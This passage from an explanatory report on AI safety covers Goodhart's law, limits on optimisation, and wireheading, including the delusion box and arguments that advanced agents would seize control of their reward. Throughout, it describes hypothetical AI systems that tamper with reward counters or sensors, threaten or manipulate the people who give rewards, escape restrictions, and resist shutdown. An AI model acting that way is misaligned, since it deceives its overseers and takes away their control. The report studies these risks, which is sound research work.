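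Marklund and colleagues point out that companies often stop training early and then leave a system unchanged once people use it. It is an open question whether such a system behaves as if it were maximising anything. They nevertheless claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. The definitions may be that general, but the conclusion that such objectives lead to catastrophe depends on the assumptions above.

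### Where strong optimisation does no harm

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores points for breaking them. AI systems trained to maximise the score have become far better than people at the game, and nothing has gone wrong. The score isn't a perfect measure of what people want. Bricks further back are worth more, so a trained system tends to aim for them first, which at worst makes the game slightly slower than a person watching might prefer.

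As in Breakout, the score in the boat-racing game where an agent drove in circles usually reflects good play. But a player on the boat course could get a very high score without finishing the race. Breakout's rules allow no way to score highly without breaking bricks, so more training within those rules can't uncover a harmful strategy.

Breakout is a counterexample to the claim that stronger optimisation of an imperfect proxy always leads to worse outcomes. The claim may still hold elsewhere, because if the system playing Breakout could also alter the computer that runs the game, it would have many more ways to raise the score, and nobody would have checked them. Designers could limit a powerful optimiser to small, closed tasks, but much of the commercial interest in AI agents comes from large, open-ended ones.

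### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) discuss the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". It is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, so it could be true even if nobody ever built an agent powerful enough for it to matter. They take no position on whether it is true, and ask what kind of model could test the usual argument for it.

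That argument starts from the difficulty of defining ideas such as "happiness" or "being alive" in physical terms, which makes any stated goal imperfect. An agent with an imperfect goal has a reason to use up its surroundings, which people need to survive, because almost anything can serve as a resource. A powerful enough agent could get round restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself over WiFi, or damage its cameras so that it no longer sees the chalk.

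A model that leaves out any of these steps can't test the argument. For example, a model in which the agent has one button labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" leaves out the difficulty of defining harm. It must be possible to change almost everything in the model, and human extinction must be possible. The model must also include at least one way round restrictions, such as other agents to manipulate or safeguards that are themselves part of the world. To prove anything, researchers must be able to work out which strategies are close to optimal.

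The real world meets every condition except the last, while some versions of poker meet the last but hardly any of the others. Each added condition makes a model harder to analyse, so one that meets them all may be too complex for anyone to solve. Experiments could replace proofs, but they might require building the kind of AI that poses the risk. Kovarik and colleagues conjecture that the danger, whether or not it is real, might be "invisible to current scientific methods". They allow that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model.

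By these standards, the theorem about bits can't test the argument for extinction. Its outcomes are labels with rewards attached, and it includes no people, no resources to use up and no restrictions to get round. Breakout doesn't meet them either, so a harmless result in Breakout is no evidence that a powerful agent in the real world would be harmless.

Maier and colleagues are more willing to draw a conclusion about actual systems. They rely on results on thick-tailed errors by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi. Nobody can measure those tails for a goal that nobody can write down. But the error can grow in any direction the proxy leaves unconstrained, so Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They also argue that agents with almost any goal have a reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, which would lead to an irreversible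 loss of control. They acknowledge that some philosophers dispute this last step.

The step about tails is also weak. An error with many sources is larger on average, but it doesn't necessarily have a thick tail, since a sum of many independent light-tailed errors is still light-tailed. Not knowing which case applies is also no reason by itself to expect the worst one. But if loss of control would be irreversible, even a modest chance of the harmful case could justify the practical conclusion that optimisation should be limited before anyone knows where the harm begins.

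### Optimising less

Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited amount of optimisation can help, in a theorem they call *Goldilocks' Law*. An agent starts from policies that look equally good in advance, and its designers choose an optimisation pressure λ. The agent maximises λ times the average proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from its starting behaviour. It therefore chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is that policy's expected proxy reward.

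For example, suppose that of 1,000 such policies, 900 are useless (U = 0, V = 0), 99 are good (U = 1, V = 1), and one is disastrous (U = 2, V = −10). With no pressure, average V is about 0.09. It rises to 0.18 when λ is about 1.4, falls to zero at about 2.3, and reaches about −4.3 at 4.6. The average proxy reward rises the whole time, so designers watching it would see no sign of trouble.

The theorem holds for any limit on the proxy's information, however small. If some starting policies are better than others, some proxy within the limit, optimised at some pressure above zero, beats the best policy anyone could have picked blindly. The proof constructs this proxy by mixing a weak signal of the true goal with random noise. At very low pressure, the noise cancels out on average and the signal makes good policies slightly more likely.

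But this proves only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. Designers who already have a proxy can't use the theorem to find the right λ, or to tell whether one exists for their proxy. The gain may also be tiny, since a proxy with almost no information justifies almost no pressure.

Early stopping ends optimisation before it reaches the maximum. Neth mentions that Karwowski and colleagues suggest it for reinforcement learning. In the earlier picture, where the proxy and the true goal are two tilted planes above a map of policies, guaranteeing that the true goal keeps rising would require the designers to know a limit on the angle between the planes' uphill directions on the map. Suppose they know that this angle is at most 30 degrees. Any step within 60 degrees of the proxy's uphill direction then raises the true goal too. Training can start straight up the proxy's plane. When it reaches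 the edge of the map, it has to slide along the edge, and the designers should stop it once its path turns 60 degrees away from the proxy's uphill direction.

Stopping early gives up any further gains that designers could have made safely, and those who are less sure of their proxy must stop sooner. The method also requires them to know the angle between the proxy and the true goal, but this is hard to establish when nobody has written the goal down. Gao and colleagues could see when to stop only because their experiments had a stand-in for the true goal. Maier and colleagues propose stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. But they also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and if so, nobody can say how large that margin is.

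Jessica Taylor proposed another method, quantilization, while she was a researcher at MIRI. MIRI introduced her work with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans of human traders, ranks them by U, and draws at random from the best fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any non-negative measure of harm, including harms the designers never thought of, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the original distribution.

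If one human plan in a million would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan on each draw. The same limit applies to beneficial plans, so if one plan in a billion would lead to a cure for some disease, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing one. It is therefore poorly suited to problems that people almost never solve.

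The protection also weakens with repetition. Over ten years of daily trading, or about 2,500 plans, the chance of at least one crash could rise from 0.25% with a human trader to about 22% with a quantilizer. The increase can be larger if a disaster takes several unusual steps and the agent chooses each step separately. Suppose a human trader has a one in 1,000 chance of taking each of three steps, so that all three happen once in a billion cases. A quantilizer with q = 1% could have a one in ten chance of taking each step, so that all three happen once in 1,000 cases, which is a million times as often.

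The guarantee also assumes that the starting distribution is safe. A thousand harmless examples do little to show whether disasters occur once in a million plans or once in ten thousand, and with q = 1% the higher rate could mean one disaster in every hundred draws. Designers would usually have to sample from a model that imitates people, and the model may make mistakes that people never would.

### Changing the objective along the way

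All these methods keep the objective fixed, but designers could revise it as they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a changing proxy can lead to the best attainable state. At each stage, they measure how much true utility each feature adds per unit of resources. The proxy then tracks only the features with the highest and lowest ratios, while the others stay constant.

In their platform example, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with 8 of revenue, 5 of engagement, 3 of diversity and 1.4 of well-being, a total of about 17.4. Adding a little well-being uses the least of the limit and adding a little revenue uses the most, so the first proxy counts only those two. Maximising it gives about 5.7 of each and leaves the other two unchanged, for a total of about 19.5. A second proxy that counts revenue and diversity then raises the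 total to about 19.9, close to the maximum of 20.

Neth objects that the method requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, even though a proxy was used because nobody could do this. The method also requires holding the other features constant and relies on Compactness, an assumption he considers too strong.

Neth proposes a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". The designers optimise the best proxy they have until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop, look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule doesn't guarantee the best state, or even any improvement, since things might get worse from the first step. It also depends on the agent letting people switch it off.

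Capability matters most for this rule when a decline takes time to notice. Suppose the school's true results follow V = U − U²/40, which peaks at V = 10 when U = 20, and the board sees changes in V six months late. If U rises by 2 points a month, V starts to fall after ten months. By the time the board sees this, U has reached 32 and V has dropped to 6.4, which is still better than at the start. If a stronger optimiser raises the same proxy by 4 points a month, and the board's delay is unchanged, the board stops it at U = 44, when V is −4.4 and the school is worse off than at the start.

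Neth adds that the board would have to know why things were getting worse. If an economic slump caused the decline, stopping would mean giving up a useful proxy. An improvement with some outside cause could also hide the damage a proxy was doing.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should learn people's preferences continually while they act. People can correct what they see the agent doing, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up clues from its surroundings. In the example with a billion lists, an agent that found out which list was attainable before asking would need a few bits of information instead of billions.

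That benefit depends on people being able to judge an outcome before it happens, and on the agent describing it accurately. An agent that asks about everything is also slow and takes up people's time. And an agent could become certain of the wrong thing and stop treating objections as evidence, as in Yudkowsky's heroin example.

Kovarik and colleagues warn that the process of revision can itself become a target. An agent that keeps learning from human feedback is, in effect, maximising people's approval over the long term, so it may gain more by influencing what people approve of than by finding out what they want. Marklund and colleagues don't prove that continual learning would prevent a catastrophe, and they leave the question of when it would to future research.

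## What counts as wireheading

An agent that gains more by influencing people's approval than by learning what they want is interfering with the source of its own score. Researchers define wireheading in different ways, and only some definitions include this. The word comes from fiction about people with electrodes in their brains, and that fiction drew on experiments with rats. Pressing a button to stimulate one's own brain isn't always enjoyable.

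### Self-stimulating rats

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University were passing brief electric currents through electrodes in rats' brains. Olds noticed that one rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a current, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). X-rays suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, but nobody definitively verified this, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*.

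*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) describes the next step, which was to let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. The design and figures given here come from SimpleStudy's revision notes for students, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The experiment used 15 rats, with electrodes in different places. Each day, a rat's lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once.

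The four rats with septal electrodes responded in 75–92% of intervals when the lever delivered current and in 6–21% when it didn't. A rat with an electrode in the hippocampus responded at similar rates in both conditions (11% and 14%). Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate never responded while the current was on but did so in 21–31% of intervals once it was off, which suggests that the current was unpleasant. Most sites had only one or two rats, so the comparison between sites was rough, but the septal result was clear. Olds and Milner called the reward's control over the animals "extreme" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

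*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates of pedal-pressing from later experiments. A rat whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal stimulated the posterior hypothalamus, rats commonly pressed it around 5,000 times an hour. Rates reached 7,000 at one site in the midbrain but were only about 200 at the front of the forebrain.

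Olds considered whether the rats were pressing the pedal out of a compulsion caused by being shut in a small box, and not to get the current. To test this, he put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth. In another experiment, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. They tolerated more pain to reach the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to reach a meal.

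The popular story that the rats pressed until they dropped is roughly right for some electrode sites. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. But a rat with a septal electrode, which pressed the pedal 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, made only 1,000 presses in 24 hours when the pedal was always available. Later experimenters got rats to starve themselves by offering food and stimulation at the same time, for only a limited period each day.

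### Wanting without liking

Doctors have seen similar behaviour in people. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used the stimulator all day and neglected her family and her personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She carried on despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

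Portenoy and his co-authors concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case can't establish how common this is, but it does show that someone can pursue a signal compulsively without approving of the pursuit. The patient asked others to take the device away, which makes her much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She also reported pleasure, so her case isn't evidence that the pursuit can occur without it.

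There is some evidence that people do not always stimulate their own brains for pleasure. In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of two patients and recorded what they said about the stimulation. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports in its abstract that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

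The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues explained how this could happen by separating *wanting* a reward from *liking* it. In rats, researchers judge liking from the animal's facial reactions to a taste, and wanting from how much effort it will make to get the reward, as *On the physiology of jouissance* explains. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, mainly affects the effort, although scientists long thought it was the source of pleasure. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and eat more, but their liking reactions don't reliably change.

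Results in people are similar. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, doesn't increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. When L-DOPA or amphetamine causes a surge of dopamine, the size of the surge poorly predicts how much people like the drug, but better predicts how much more of it they want. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that this kind of wanting needn't be conscious.

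Olds and Milner measured their rats' effort by counting lever presses. The rats clearly wanted the electrical stimulation and may well have enjoyed it, but the presses alone can't establish enjoyment. So a definition of wireheading for machines can leave pleasure out, and an AI system's relentless pursuit of its reward signal is no evidence that the system enjoys the signal or endorses the pursuit.

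### The model of Everitt and Hutter

The word "wireheading" is associated with the science fiction writer Larry Niven. In his 1969 novella, now called *Death by Ecstasy*, and in later stories, a "wirehead" is someone who runs a current into the pleasure centres of the brain. Wireheads usually die because they neglect everything else. AI researchers borrowed the word for systems that take control of their own reward.

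Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a precise meaning. Their example is an agent that gets a reward for winning at chess. The model has three steps:

1. The agent acts, and the world ends up in some state s. This includes the position on the board and the condition of the agent's sensors.
2. A judge looks at the state and gives an *inner reward*, ř = u(s), where u is the true utility function. Here ř is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.
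3. The agent never sees ř. It receives an *observed reward*, r = d(ř), where d stands for whatever happens to the reward on the way.

In the report's earlier symbols, ř is the true goal V and r is the proxy U. If nothing has gone wrong, d leaves the reward unchanged, so r = ř. Wireheading means acting so that d no longer leaves the reward unchanged. An agent that sets its sensor to report a win every time has made d(1), d(0) and d(−1) all equal to 1. In the model, d is part of the state of the world, so an agent can change it by acting, just as it can move a piece.

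Designers would struggle to list in advance every action that would change d. Everitt and Hutter suggest a check that doesn't need such a list. The agent makes two predictions about any state it might bring about: how likely it is to receive each reward there, and how likely that reward is to be the correct one for the state, given what the agent knows about u. It may choose only actions for which the two predictions match. Suppose the agent has no idea which positions count as wins. It should think there is a one in three chance that 1 is the correct reward for a given state. If it is nevertheless certain it will receive a reward of 1, it has probably planned to interfere with the sensor.

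Everitt and Hutter accept that this is weaker than requiring d to be intact. For example, a sensor that swapped wins and losses would pass if the agent thought them equally likely. But this swap wouldn't raise the agent's expected reward, so the agent would have no reason to make it.

### What an agent can interfere with

The function d covers everything between the true value of a state and the number the agent receives, and an agent could interfere at several points. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has discussed an AI that gets a reward for raising air pressure. It might rewrite the counter that stores its reward, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who set the reward. The table lists these and two other kinds of interference, with the equivalents for a school.

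| What the agent changes | A school | The air-pressure AI |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded number | A teacher alters the marks after the test | It rewrites the counter, or alters the wire that feeds it |
| The inputs to the reward function | The teacher gives the examiner scripts that older pupils wrote | It makes the barometer read too high |
| The reward function itself | The teacher rewrites the marking scheme so that any answer earns full marks | It edits the formula that turns readings into reward |
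| The people who supply the reward | The teacher threatens the examiner | It threatens the people who set the reward |

All of these are wireheading by Everitt and Hutter's definition, because the number goes up while the air pressure, or what the pupils know, stays the same. The threat involves no equipment, but frightened people who report a success they don't believe in have the same effect as a rigged wire.

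The targets are still worth separating, because protecting one does little to protect the others. For example, a locked counter will still store a false reading, and an honest examiner can still be given the wrong scripts to mark.

Interference with the reward function is harder to classify when that function is inside the agent. An agent that edits a separate program that calculates its reward is changing d. If it instead edits the goals it uses to choose its actions, it is changing itself, which Everitt and Hutter treat as a related but separate problem.

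Cases where the AI changes people's minds are even harder to classify. Suppose the air-pressure AI doesn't threaten anyone but gradually gets people to like whatever weather they have, so that they sincerely give high rewards. The AI has corrupted the reward if u stands for what they wanted before, but if u stands for what they want now, ř has risen along with r, d is intact, and there is no wireheading. The definition doesn't specify which preferences u should stand for, so somebody first has to choose which ones to judge the outcome by, as with the novelist who came to enjoy her assistant's praise.

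### Where the line blurs

Suppose the air-pressure AI seals its barometer in a box and heats the air inside from 20°C to 50°C. The pressure in the box rises by about 10%, from a typical 1,013 hectopascals to about 1,117. The barometer is accurate, the wire and the counter are untouched, and the people who give the reward are honest and unafraid.

If u is the pressure at the barometer, the AI has done what its designers asked, and this isn't wireheading. Armstrong would probably disagree, since the AI has taken control of what its instrument measures and left the weather alone. If u is the pressure across the region, this is wireheading by Everitt and Hutter's definition too, because r has gone up and ř has not. The second reading is more sensible, because a weather-controlling AI is meant to change the weather, not just the air in a box. But we can apply the definition only after somebody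 has specified the true goal, and people use proxies largely because that is hard to do.

An outcome can also be terrible without wireheading. If the AI raised the pressure over the whole region and kept it there, it might cause a drought. The barometers would still be measuring the pressure accurately, but the designers would have asked for the wrong thing.

Ordinary measurement errors also make wireheading harder to define. Everitt and Hutter assume that r equals ř unless the agent deliberately interferes. This is reasonable for chess, where a judge can look at the board, but the raters who score an AI assistant make mistakes even without interference. A gap between r and ř should therefore count as wireheading only if the agent caused it. Otherwise, a pupil with a lenient examiner would be wireheading. Even then, it isn't always clear whether the agent has changed the measurement or found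 a flaw that was already there.

A well-known robot is a borderline case of wireheading. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. It didn't touch the camera or the people watching. One could say that the robot falsified the inputs to the reward, or that the designers had in effect rewarded the appearance of a grasp. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ in whether they treat the camera's view as part of the measuring equipment or part of the world.

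### Goodhart's law and the choice of remedy

Wireheading can be seen as a limiting case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy carries no information about the goal. Suppose that wins, draws and losses are equally likely in the chess example. An accurate reward then carries about 1.58 bits of information about the result. If the agent makes its sensor report draws as wins, this drops to about 0.92 bits. If the sensor always reports a win, it drops to zero.

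The schools with power-law errors came close to this limit, since average V among the very top scorers fell back to the average for all schools. But their more ordinary scores still carried information about quality, whereas a sensor stuck at 1 provides none. Partial interference, such as reporting draws as wins, is also wireheading, but only complete interference reaches the limit. A reward without information doesn't prove that things have gone badly, since the agent might keep winning at chess even though its reward would give it no reason to.

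Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, argue for distinguishing wireheading from a badly chosen reward, even if wireheading is an extreme Goodhart effect. In the reward hacking that researchers usually see, they say, the reward function measures what its designers built it to measure, but this is a poor match for what the designers wanted. In wireheading, by their account, the agent interferes with the measurement. They still call wireheading a subset of reward hacking, which fits the broad sense of that term (any high score that fails the true goal) better than it fits their own description.

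They draw the distinction because the two problems need different remedies. A poor reward function needs a better specification, whereas preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot come to control its reward. One way to tell which remedy a case needs is to imagine that the designers had written down the true goal perfectly and used it as the reward function. The boat-racing agent would then gain nothing by driving in circles, but an agent that could rewrite its counter would gain as much as before.

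By this test, the heated box is wireheading, because even a perfect definition of regional air pressure doesn't help if the only reading comes from inside the box. The gripper is also wireheading if a single camera is the only check on whether it has grasped the object, although Africa and Ting list it as reward hacking. A second camera would probably fix the gripper problem.

An assistant's flattery can earn reward in two ways. Some raters recognise the flattery and reward it because they like it. This is mostly a specification problem, since clearer instructions to the raters might fix it. Other raters believe the flattery and think they are rewarding an honest answer. Telling them to reward honesty wouldn't help, because they think they already do. This second case is closer to wireheading, even if the assistant is unaware of what it is doing.

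Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one version the grade was the reward, so a model could get full marks for nonsense without breaking into anything. Everitt and Hutter's account doesn't fit this case well, because there was never an accurate signal for the model to corrupt. Africa and Ting instead call an action task-focused if it affects the observed reward only by changing the state of the world, and they count exploiting any other route as wireheading. Giving oneself a high grade clearly qualifies. The heated box is still a problem for their definition, because the air in the box is also part of the world.

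In another version, the models graded themselves in the same way, but the grade didn't affect the reward, which came from an outside measure of accuracy. On a summarising task, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. Separating the grade from the reward removed some of the inflation, as one would expect if wireheading had caused that part, but more than half remained. The models couldn't have raised their reward with a grade that didn't affect it, so Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence.

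The remaining gap on summaries may be partly an artefact of ROUGE, the accuracy measure used for them. ROUGE compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answers are clear, the models barely inflated their grades when the grades didn't count. Closing the gap on summaries may therefore require a better measure of summary quality as well as a less confident model, and stricter control over who sets the reward would not help with either.

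## Whether a capable agent would choose to wirehead

Suppose an AI system runs a factory. A counter records how many useful items the factory has made, and the system's reward is the number on the counter. The system can carry out either of two plans and can predict the result of each. Under plan A, it makes 100 items and the counter reads 100. Under plan B, it makes nothing and sets the counter to a million.

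A system that picks the plan with the most future reward will pick plan B. A system that judges plans by its goal of having useful items exist will pick plan A, because plan B produces none. A trained system may not compare plans like this. It does whatever its training reinforced, which might be making items, setting counters or some mixture of the two. Much of the disagreement over whether capable agents would wirehead comes from people having different kinds of agent in mind.

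### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device that sits between an agent and the world and can replace anything the agent would have observed. At each step, the agent acts on the world and writes a program for this *delusion box*, which at first passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control of its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau worked out what four idealised agents would do with it.

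The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises a reward between 0 and 1 per step. Since the reward is part of what it observes, it can program the box to show 1 forever. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability p, and that if the box does exist, ignoring it would earn an average reward of r̄. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Ignoring it is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), even if honest work earns the maximum whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore start using the box no later than when

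p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will switch by the time it is 67% sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. If exploring can make an agent almost certain, it will eventually switch even if it is very successful honestly.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to actually reach the goal, but could use the box to fake the right observations in two. Trying the box is then worthwhile if the chance that it exists is more than 1 in 256.

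The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show something monotonous. The *knowledge-seeking agent* values observations that rule out hypotheses about the world. The box shows only what the agent programmed it to show, so the agent learns nothing about the outside world from it and has no lasting use for it.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of them have full proofs. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent is hard to fault, given how they define that agent. But the three agents that use the box all have utility functions that refer only to their own observations, so it isn't surprising that they would rather control these than the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI. Such an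 agent would be little use to the factory's owners, though, because it would make items only if that taught it something.

### Reward as a message

Designers might try to avoid the delusion box problem by building an agent that treats reward as information about what they want, much as a pupil takes a good mark to mean the answer was right. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent would interfere with its reward too, because it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents.

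In the factory, the counter has always been accurate. The agent's experience therefore fits two hypotheses equally well: that its goal is to make items, and that its goal is to have a high number on the counter. To get from this ambiguity to plan B, the argument needs several further premises, which for the factory are roughly these:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its reward.
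2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the counter hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. It has so many possible actions that at least one of them would probably give it control of the counter.
6. It would probably defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

The first two assumptions are mild for any capable agent. A person in the agent's position would think of the counter hypothesis within minutes.

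The third and fourth premises depend on each other. Suppose the agent can make the counter read 101 after producing 100 items and see whether its reward follows the counter or the actual number of items. The reward will follow the counter, because the engineers wired it that way. If the agent loses about one item by running the test and would gain a million if it succeeded, the test is worth running as long as the agent gives the counter hypothesis more than about a one in a million chance. Designers who wanted to rely on a bias against that hypothesis would need one strong enough to push its probability below that threshold, and they would need to keep it strong enough as the possible gain grew.

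The owners could try to correct the agent by sending an inspector, who finds the warehouse empty and cuts the reward to zero. But the agent receives this correction as a number too, so it can conclude that its goal is whatever number finally reaches it, and that it should have interfered with the inspector as well as the counter. This is why Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward itself was the goal.

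The last two premises are about power more than goals. The blog post *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* from Towards AI accepts that the fifth fails for a system with few possible actions, but points out that internet access would give an advanced AI many more. It also compares beating such an AI to beating AlphaGo at Go. The comparison is weak because both players in Go have the same kinds of move, whereas the factory's owners start with control of the building and its power supply.

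Cohen and colleagues have concerns about several proposed remedies, including agents that plan only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, and quantilization. The ambiguity they describe is real, and it affects even agents that aren't trying to maximise reward for its own sake. But it arises only if the agent forms explicit hypotheses about its goal from the reward it receives and then uses them to plan. Whether a given training method produces such an agent is a separate question.

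### Goals about the world

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent would protect its goals from change and avoid counterfeit satisfaction. If the factory agent wants useful items to exist, it can predict that after plan B a large number will satisfy it even though the warehouse will be empty. It judges that future worthless by its current goal, so it has a reason to leave the counter alone and to stop anyone from rewriting its goal.

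Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of the claim that agents protect their goals. Suppose an agent always takes the best available action by its present goal, and could switch to a different program with a different goal. The switch would be an improvement by the present goal only if the new program at some point made a better choice by that goal than the old one would. This is impossible because the old program already chooses as well as possible. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain and that nothing outside it can read or write its program.

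This proof applies to every goal, so it doesn't settle which plan the agent picks. An agent that wants a high number on the counter will protect that goal just as firmly and choose plan B. Ring and Orseau similarly argue that the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is useful, would still use the delusion box. Goal preservation therefore leads to plan A only if the agent's original goal was about items.

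Hibbard proposed a way to give an agent such a goal. The agent first learns a model of its surroundings from what it does and observes, then calculates utility from the state of the model instead of from its observations. He compares this with his concern for his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

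In one of his two examples, the agent can see a switch that is either on or off. Every four steps the switch takes a new setting at random, and the agent scores 1 for each correct guess about its next setting. An agent that watches the switch can be certain about three guesses in four and gets half of the rest right, for an average of 0.875. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but it chooses not to, because it would lose track of the switch and average only 0.5.

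The example shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid deluding itself, but partly because it needs information to score well. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to prefer continuing to observe. He offers only examples, not a proof that covers a broad class of agents.

Connecting the goal to the agent's model is a more serious difficulty. The engineers write a description of a "useful item", and the agent looks for a match in its learned model. If the best match is an entry on the counter, the agent will choose plan B. Its utility still depends on the state of the world, because the counter is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter give a formal example, in which the utility function ranks states by the reward the agent receives in them after any tampering.

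Hibbard accepts that descriptions may fail to match anything, but expects designers to manage well enough in the physical world. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. That is true, but an agent could have an excellent model of the factory, including its counter, and still have a goal that refers to the wrong part of it.

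### What training reinforces

Omohundro and Hibbard discuss agents whose goals somebody has specified, but most current systems get their tendencies from training. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such training doesn't normally make reward the system's goal. In common forms of reinforcement learning, reward only strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. Nothing in this process requires the system to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

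Suppose that during training the factory system earned all its reward by making items and never touched the counter. The algorithm would have strengthened the system's tendencies to fetch materials and assemble parts, but not any tendency to set the counter, because the system had never done that. When the system later becomes able to reach the counter, it may have no more interest in setting it than a person who has never taken heroin has in trying it. It might even avoid the counter if it understood that a huge reward would change what it cared about.

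Turner didn't claim that no trained system could come to pursue reward. Exploration is one of several ways it might happen. If the system alters the counter by chance in one training run out of 10,000, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 100,000 runs. In the simplest algorithms, the strength of an adjustment is proportional to the reward, so a single accident with a reward of a million would reinforce setting the counter 10,000 times as strongly as an ordinary run reinforces making items, unless the engineers had capped the reward.

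A system could also learn to wirehead without an accident involving the counter. One trained on thousands of different tasks might be rewarded for items in one task, correct sums in another and polite answers in a third. It could do well on all of them by working out how each one is scored and aiming for that. A system that is good at modelling its own training could therefore learn to aim for the score in general, and might set the counter the first time it had the chance. This account is plausible, but a system could also do well on many tasks by learning to follow each task's instructions.

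Turner's argument is also weaker for systems that plan by predicting reward. If a program predicts the results of each plan, estimates the future reward and takes the plan with the highest estimate, it optimises reward because its programmers designed it to. It will choose plan B once its predictions include the counter.

Ring and Orseau's conclusion is compatible with Turner's, because they define their agent as a reward maximiser and he disputes that training normally produces one. I think his argument is good evidence against assuming that a capable system will wirehead just because it learned through reward. It is much weaker evidence that a particular system won't, since that depends on what its training reinforced. Experiments with language models have found both honest work and tampering.

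### Learning from reward without chasing it

If the motive to wirehead comes from how an agent uses its reward, designers could change that use. In Everitt and Hutter's proposal, *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function.

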